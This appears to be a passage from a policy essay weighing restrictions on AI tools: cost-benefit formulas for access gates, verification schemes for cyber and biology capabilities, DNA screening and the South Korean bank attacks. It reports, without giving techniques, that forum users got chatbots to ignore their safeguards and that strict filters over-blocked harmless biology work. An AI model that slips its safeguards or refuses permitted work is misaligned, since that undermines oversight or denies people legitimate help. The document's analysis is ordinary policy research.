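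Hospital staff can also physically harm patients with a tool that leaks no data. Suppose a doctor builds an app to list patients overdue for a blood test, but it leaves out anyone whose record has two surnames. With a private account, she would have to type in the patients herself, and she would probably notice if one she knew was missing. With a hospital account, the app could draw on the records of a whole ward, and nurses who had never met her might rely on it. A patient could then miss a test without anyone being malicious or especially careless. Of the three workplaces, the hospital is where company access seems to add the most danger. It is also where the lack of an approved tool could do the most harm to privacy, if doctors paste patients' notes into private chatbots.

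A biology laboratory is different because the employer has already supplied what is hardest to get. Its scientists have training, equipment and materials, and many have the tacit knowledge that the novices in Hong's trial lacked. These conditions multiply each other's effect, so advice that would be useless to a marketing assistant could make a real difference to one of these scientists. But a scientist can get that advice from a private account and remember it at work, so the danger of combining the job with AI exists whether or not the employer pays for the AI.

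Company access would add to what anyone can buy if it restricted biology questions less than the public version does, or if the AI agent could order materials or run equipment. An agent that ran equipment could also spread an ordinary error, such as a mislabelled sample, through weeks of experiments before anyone noticed. The laboratory's receptionist would gain little from a company or private account, since she would still need practical skills and permission to use the equipment. If the laboratory refused its scientists ordinary company accounts, those with bad intentions could use private ones, and the laboratory would have no record of their questions.

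## Where restrictions are justified, and what kind

The argument's last premise is that restricting access prevents more harm than it causes. Whether it does depends on the restriction. A gate is a condition someone must meet before using a capability, reaching data, obtaining materials or releasing what they built. Examples include an identity check that users must pass before an AI model helps them with hacking, and the administrator's approval that the clerk may need before her booking app goes public.

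### A test for a gate

A restriction is easier to justify when the harm is severe and hard to undo. It also has to withhold something that would-be builders lack. Restricting AI advice prevents very little if they have the know-how but can't get the materials, or if they can get the same result from a ready-made kit or another company's model. A good restriction stops most harmful users and few ordinary ones, and does little harm to the ordinary users it stops.

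These considerations fit into one calculation:

Net benefit = A × s × (1 − d) × H − U × f × c

A is the number of harmful events expected in a year without the gate, s is the share of them that the gate stops, d is the share of stopped events that happen anyway by another route, and H is the damage from each event. For a gate on AI, A should include only events that wouldn't happen without AI. U is the number of ordinary uses, f is the share that the gate blocks or delays, and c is the loss from each block or delay. Most of these numbers are guesses, but the formula shows which guesses matter.

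The first example is a leaking internal app, with invented figures. A company's staff publish 1,000 small apps a year, and each saves $2,000 worth of time. Five of the apps would leak customer data, and each leak would cost $50,000. If the company bans the tool, staff stop building half of the apps and build the other half on private accounts. A specialist takes four hours to review an app, at $100 an hour, and catches four out of five leaks. Only 100 of the apps are public or hold customer data, and all five that would leak are among them.

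| Gate | Leaks prevented | Harm prevented | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the tool | 2.5 | $125,000 | $1,000,000 | −$875,000 |
| Review every app | 4 | $200,000 | $400,000 | −$200,000 |
| Review only public apps and apps with customer data | 4 | $200,000 | $40,000 | +$160,000 |

Selective review is easily the best option, and it would still pay for itself if its criteria missed half of the leaking apps. A hospital might reasonably review everything instead. If each leak cost $5 million and the criteria missed one risky app in ten, reviewing everything would prevent another 0.4 leaks a year, worth $2 million, for an extra $360,000. But even the hospital would do worse with a ban than with either kind of review, because so much of the app building would move to private accounts.

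Suppose a new AI model could give anyone expert help with dangerous pathogens, adding 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of an outbreak that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $1 billion a year. Suppose also that restricting this help to verified biologists would prevent only half of that loss, because some attackers would get verified or find another route. The restriction would also block a million harmless requests a year from students, patients and scientists, at a cost of $100 each. It would then prevent an expected $500 million of damage a year at a cost of $100 million.

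Nearly everyone this gate blocks is harmless. If it stopped five would-be attackers a year, it would block 200,000 harmless requests for each of them. In the company, by contrast, one in 25 selective reviews prevents a leak. A false-alarm rate that would be far too high for office apps can be acceptable for pathogens because the harm is so much larger.

The weak point in this calculation is the added risk of 1 in 1,000, because nobody knows the true figure. The biosecurity forecasters surveyed after the Hong trial thought a fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success would add about 4 in 1,000 to the risk, but that was also a guess. The gate breaks even if the added risk is 1 in 5,000. If shortages of materials and practical skill kept the added risk down to 1 in 100,000, the gate would cost twenty times what it saved.

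The two cases also need gates at different points. The clerk means well, so her employer can check her app just before she releases it, and can take it down later if the check missed a problem. Someone deliberately making a pathogen won't submit it for review, and nobody can recall it after release, so the gate has to come earlier, when they ask for the know-how or order the materials.

### Refusals, filters and verified users

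AI companies can restrict a model by training it to refuse certain requests. Some also use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that flag risky requests. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic's safeguards automatically block prohibited cyber activity, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Users have to go through a verification scheme for riskier cyber work that both attackers and defenders do.

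A cruder restriction would be to give staff a chatbot but not a coding agent. Data on the accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse give little support for this. About 80% of those users had used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, but those who used only the chat window had similar risk scores. The chat window is therefore enough for some people to do worrying things. The figures don't show how many people a chat-only rule would deter, because they cover only accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail.

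Strict filters have hurt ordinary users most in biology. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to an older model, Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. Anthropic blocked the questions because, in its own tests, the model could give a would-be bioweapon maker "significant uplift", including abilities "they could not find anywhere else". If that is right, the block does well on two parts of the test for justified restrictions, because know-how is a real obstacle and there is no good substitute for the model yet. But it did badly at separating dangerous users from people who wanted to understand a blood test.

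In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its classifiers follow, and biology blocks fell by about 85%. Sensitive subjects such as virology and toxicology remained restricted. They are hard to unblock safely because the same work can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. For example, a scientist developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against.

Blocks fell again in November with Fable 5.2, by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology compared with Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's early figures (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The company considers the new safeguards just as robust, which would mean that most of the blocks it removed were false alarms. The number of blocks can't confirm this, because it doesn't measure how many dangerous requests now get through. Outsiders would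 need to see how often the old and new filters miss requests that experts have judged dangerous.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 together, and both are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with a beneficial use in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Someone who wants a booking app therefore gets the model's full capability, and runs into the safeguards only if they ask for something like a penetration test or help with most kinds of biology research.

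Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security professionals. According to the help page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, applicants have to show who they are, describe their security work and commit to protecting their accounts. Individuals can get only the lowest level, Defense Access. Organisations can also apply for Red Team Access and for Specialized Access, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government. The company is more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capabilities on. By default it also keeps data on how members use the models so it can look for misuse, and it can withdraw access.

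OpenAI has a similar scheme, now called Daybreak, with a Blue level for defensive work and a Red level for more advanced testing. Individuals must be at least 18 and can apply only for Blue. Paying for an account doesn't guarantee approval. Even approved users get the standard refusals until somebody switches the extra access on. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals must also pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, log in with a physical security device. The device requirement is sensible because attackers have good reason to steal a verified account.

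The two companies' access policies initially differed more. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Anthropic was giving its strongest model to only about 40 organisations, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) said that defenders should have broad access, but that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". By the autumn both companies had adopted similar designs, with a modest level of access open to individuals and higher levels reserved for organisations.

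These schemes weaken the case against workforce roll-outs. Anthropic lets an organisation's administrators choose which employees get the extra access. OpenAI advises administrators to turn on such access only for the roles that need it, not for the whole workspace. A company can therefore give 100,000 people a coding agent and 20 of them the version that helps with attacks. The rest can still use the ordinary models to review code and fix known problems.

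Verification is limited because it checks identity and occupation better than intentions. The alleged leader of the Seoul gang once carried out mock attacks for a security company, so he might have looked like a good applicant on paper. All the people in Anthropic's published biology cases were working scientists. Requiring credentials keeps out beginners but admits some of the people who could do the most damage, so monitoring after approval matters.

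A company can also limit what people use a capability for. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside the verification scheme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses and tracks whether someone has fixed them. This gives customers much of the defensive benefit without giving them an unrestricted hacking assistant. An attacker with a copy of somebody else's code could still learn something from a scan, so such a product needs its own limits.

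### Gates inside the company

None of these model gates would help much with the clerk's booking app, because a request for a tool to book meeting rooms both looks and is harmless, so her employer has to deal with the risk.

The least burdensome restriction is to make new apps private by default. If only logged-in colleagues can open a new app, the clerk has to expose hers deliberately, and the company can require approval for that one step. This prevents accidents in which someone never saw the setting, but not those in which someone misunderstood it, as the later exposures on Microsoft's platform showed.

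The next gate limits the data an app can reach. The clerk can build and test her app with invented names. When it works, somebody in IT can give it access to names and office numbers in the staff directory, but not home addresses. If she then makes a mistake in the access rules, strangers learn who works in which office. Coding agents should likewise have no more access than the task requires. This gate is strong because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake.

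Review before release depends on specialists who know what to look for. They can catch flaws that neither the employee who built an app nor her AI agent thought about, but they are scarce. Microsoft reports that its own employees have built about 170,000 apps on its low-code platform. If each took four hours to review, reviewing them all would occupy about 380 people for a year.

Microsoft instead gives employees' projects a risk rating, which determines the checks they have to pass. David Johnson, who works on these controls, calls the company's approach "employee empowerment with guardrails". Employees need no permission to make a simple connection to Teams or SharePoint in their personal workspace, but they do need it to connect to Microsoft's business database in the environment for professional developers. The company also keeps an inventory of what its staff have built and monitors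 it for compliance.

The benefits can be large. Microsoft credits one employee-built revenue-processing tool with saving about $14.2 million a year. But it chose that tool as a success story, it sells the platform, and it gives no figures for how many leaks its controls have prevented. Its account is good evidence that a very large company can run a tiered system, but it provides very little information about how well the system works.

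Logs limit the damage when a restriction fails. If a company checks its inventory of apps every week, an app that leaks data might stay open for days instead of a year. The company can also use records of who opened the app to find out whether anyone took the data and which customers it needs to warn.

Denying employees the tool is the hardest of these measures to justify, since so many of them already use outside accounts at work. A ban makes more sense for one connection, such as an agent's access to live patient records, than for AI building tools in general.

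### DNA orders, 3D printers and the EU's software law

Governments and suppliers can also impose restrictions outside both the AI model and the workplace. For biology, the most promising restriction is on the sale of synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009 through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium.

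Screening DNA orders does well on the test. Most people never order DNA, so screening doesn't affect them. A supplier can hold a suspicious order while somebody looks into it, and an attacker who switches to another AI model still doesn't have the DNA. If a model's safeguards stopped half of would-be attackers and screening stopped half of the rest, a quarter would get through. The share would be higher if people who get past the safeguards also tend to be good at getting past screening.

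The law requires less than the case for screening supports. At the start of 2026, neither the United States nor the EU had a general legal duty to screen. In 2024, the US government published a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. A Senate bill introduced in early 2026 would make screening compulsory. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. The UK's 2024 guidance is voluntary.

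Screening DNA orders is least useful against a laboratory's own staff. They order through an employer with a legitimate reason to buy DNA, so the supplier learns little about them from checking the customer. The laboratory needs its own rule about who can order what, and ideally a second person to approve unusual orders.

Proposed rules for 3D printers do much worse on the test. In January 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring manufacturers to build in technology to stop their printers from making guns. Lawmakers in California and Washington State introduced similar bills. A gun part can look much like a harmless bracket or tube, so software that screens designs by shape will either block ordinary users or miss gun parts. Millions of existing printers would remain in use, and in most of the United States an adult can buy a better gun in a shop.

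The case for such rules is stronger for people who can't legally buy a gun, such as teenagers, and in countries with strict gun laws. Even a modest obstacle might put off an impulsive 15-year-old. But lawmakers would have to weigh that benefit against the burden on every school, workshop and hobbyist with a new printer. The rules also wouldn't address the office manager's bracket, which is dangerous because it may break. Workplace safety law already makes his employer responsible for that.

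The most ambitious law for software is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to design digital products securely, ship them with secure default settings and fix weaknesses for years after the sale. It entered into force in December 2024. Manufacturers have had to report weaknesses that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

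The Act covers products that a business supplies to others on the EU market. It doesn't cover apps that a company builds and uses only internally, such as the clerk's booking app and most of what citizen developers make. If the company started selling the app to other firms to install, it would become a manufacturer with all a manufacturer's duties, whoever wrote the code. The Act also mostly excludes services that customers use only through a website, so it may not cover many online app builders.

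In-house apps still carry legal duties. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires a company to protect personal data appropriately however it built the software. If the clerk's app exposes visitors' phone numbers, her employer generally has 72 hours after discovering the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The GDPR applies mainly to the result, so it gives employers a reason to set up gates but doesn't specify which ones. If an app keeps a patient's data safe but harms her by leaving her off a list, health and safety rules, and in some cases medical-device rules, have to cover the harm instead.

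### What the forums show about safeguards

Almost none of these restrictions has been properly tested. Researchers could randomly assign departments to different review rules and count the exposed apps under each, but no such study seems to exist. The best evidence on AI safeguards comes from people who want to bypass them.

Hughes and colleagues are generally sceptical of alarm about AI and cybercrime, but their findings support safeguards, which they admit may seem odd in such a critical paper. At first, forum users had little trouble getting mainstream chatbots to ignore their restrictions. After late 2024, users complained that methods were hard to find and usually stopped working within days or a week. By 2026 their attempts had become more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that the companies' safeguards were fairly successful.

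They conclude that safeguards add enough friction and cost to hold back beginners and prevent large-scale misuse of AI, but "do not and cannot deter motivated attackers".

The same study found that beginners got little out of chatbots advertised as having no restrictions, which suggests that restrictions weren't the main thing stopping them, at least for hacking. This is probably because those chatbots ran on weak models and people with little skill couldn't have used better ones well either. As models improve and need less direction, safeguards will probably matter more, because a beginner will need less skill once a request gets through.

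Safeguards also affect some crimes more than others. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of illicit AI services to measure how well safeguards work. In 2023, one seller offered fake nude images of real women for $1 each. The existence of a market suggests that buyers couldn't easily make the images themselves. But while a price of $1 per image is a considerable obstacle to somebody who wants a million images, it won't stop a man who wants to humiliate one colleague. Safeguards that add a small cost to each use work best against crimes that depend on volume, and worst against a person with a single target, such as an angry employee.

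Anthropic's misuse report describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and only one involved its Fable or Mythos models. That case concerned the illicit copying of a model's abilities. The stronger safeguards may have prevented other misuse, or attackers may have had too little time, since Fable had been public for less than three months when the period ended. Anthropic may also have missed some cases, because it can report only the misuse it detects.

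### The attacks on South Korean banks

Around the start of October 2026, cyberattacks hit at least five South Korean lenders. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attack on Shinhan Bank exposed the details of about 25,000 customers, including their incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank reported 89.

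CrowdStrike, an American security company, found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a freely available, Chinese-developed program that runs intrusion tests by itself. Korean media linked the same program to the Seoul gang. The attacker ran it mainly with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and also used models from Zhipu AI, another Chinese company, and from Elon Musk's xAI. DeepSeek and Zhipu are known for open-weight models.

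CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was probably a Chinese speaker motivated by money, and possibly working alone. In one session, a user asked for help with a security researcher's CV, giving a date of birth that implied an age of 19 but later giving the age as 26. These details may be false, so it is unclear whether the attacker was a beginner or a professional.

In this case, a gate at a single AI company would probably have caused only a short delay, because the attacker had models from at least three developers. In the formula, d would be close to 1. A gate shared by every major developer would work better, but it couldn't restrict models people had already downloaded.

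The case is weaker evidence that strict safeguards elsewhere pushed the attacker towards these models. Price or familiarity could explain the choice just as well. It is also unclear from Lee's account whether the attacker ran any model on private machines or used the developers' online services. If the attacker used the online services, the developers could have detected the activity and closed the accounts, so the problem would be poor monitoring rather than the models' open release.

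Some of the banks' own safeguards also failed. Lee Eog-weon, who chairs South Korea's Financial Services Commission, told parliament that the response had been inadequate "in some very basic areas". Fixing these basic weaknesses would protect customers whichever model the next attacker used.

### How much open-weight models undo

In Hughes and colleagues' study, forum users who turned to open-weight models they could run themselves found them far less capable and slower. The models also needed powerful hardware, and a downloaded copy doesn't improve. Restricting access to the best models therefore still hinders attackers even if they all have an alternative, because the alternative is worse.

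That benefit shrinks as open-weight models get better. Restricting access to a model mostly delays the spread of any given ability, and the value of the delay depends on how people use it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes the model's early restricted release in these terms. Through Project Glasswing, a small group of organisations that secure critical software could look for weaknesses before attackers had a comparable model. If such a group fixed 100 serious flaws a month and had an eight-month lead, attackers would have 800 fewer to find when they caught up.

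A delay is less useful in biology, where fixes are slower. Governments could still use it to set up DNA screening, stockpile protective equipment and improve outbreak detection, but if they don't, it only postpones the danger.

Controls on materials, data and release last longer than restrictions on the model. Someone who downloads an unrestricted model still needs permission to order screened DNA or read a customer database. This is a reason to prefer such controls wherever they exist, and to rely on model restrictions alone only where nothing else would stop someone with the know-how from causing serious harm. Software attacks come closest to that case, but they are also where substitutes for a restricted model are easiest to find.

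### The case for openness

The strongest reason to keep capable tools open is that defenders need them too. In a test reported by Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws, while Opus 5.5, running without its safeguards, found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 flaws. Anyone who lacks the stronger model may leave such flaws in place, and an attacker needs only one. An engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in searches for flaws.

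South Korea's network separation rules show how a restriction can hinder defenders. They cut banks' internal systems off from outside services to keep intruders out, which also makes it harder for banks to use outside AI to look for weaknesses. Financial authorities had been discussing easing the rules since June, and after the attacks Lee Eog-weon argued that there was "no choice but to use AI" in defence. But looser separation may also give intruders more ways in.

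Verification is harder on small firms than on large ones. A bank has staff to apply and to meet the security requirements. A company with four employees may have nobody who can, though attackers can scan it as easily as they scan a bank. Independent researchers, who find many of the flaws in free software, can apply as individuals but only for the lowest levels. Some organisations will fail the checks because of the country they operate in, however honest they are. A few private companies, most of them American, end up deciding who in the world may use the best defensive tools.

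Learners have the hardest time getting access. A student who wants to become a penetration tester has no employer, clients or security work to describe. OpenAI's scheme excludes anyone under 18, though many skilled hackers, both honest and malicious, start younger. If the restrictions keep learners away from the best tools, there may be fewer skilled defenders in ten years, while people willing to break rules learn on open-weight models.

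Supporters of gates can reasonably reply to most of this that the restrictions cover a small part of what the models do. Anthropic's ordinary models will still help anyone review code, fix known problems and search their own source code for weaknesses, which is most of what a small firm needs. Companies can also help people who never use the restricted model, as Anthropic is trying to do with a $35 million fund for the security of open-source software. When a specialist uses a restricted model to fix a widely used program, every small firm that installs the update is safer.

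The reply is weaker on precision. While expanding Project Glasswing, Anthropic conceded that strong and precise cybersecurity safeguards were "a major challenge" and that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built any that were robust enough. Blocked requests have fallen steeply since then, which suggests progress but also that the earlier filters stopped many people unnecessarily. Developers who want the public to accept these safeguards should publish how often they block harmless requests and how often they miss dangerous ones, and should give people a quick way to appeal.

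A university could offer students a less restricted model inside a sealed practice network, like the one in Yu and colleagues' trial, where their mistakes could damage only the exercise. This would be better than making learners wait for access until they have a job.
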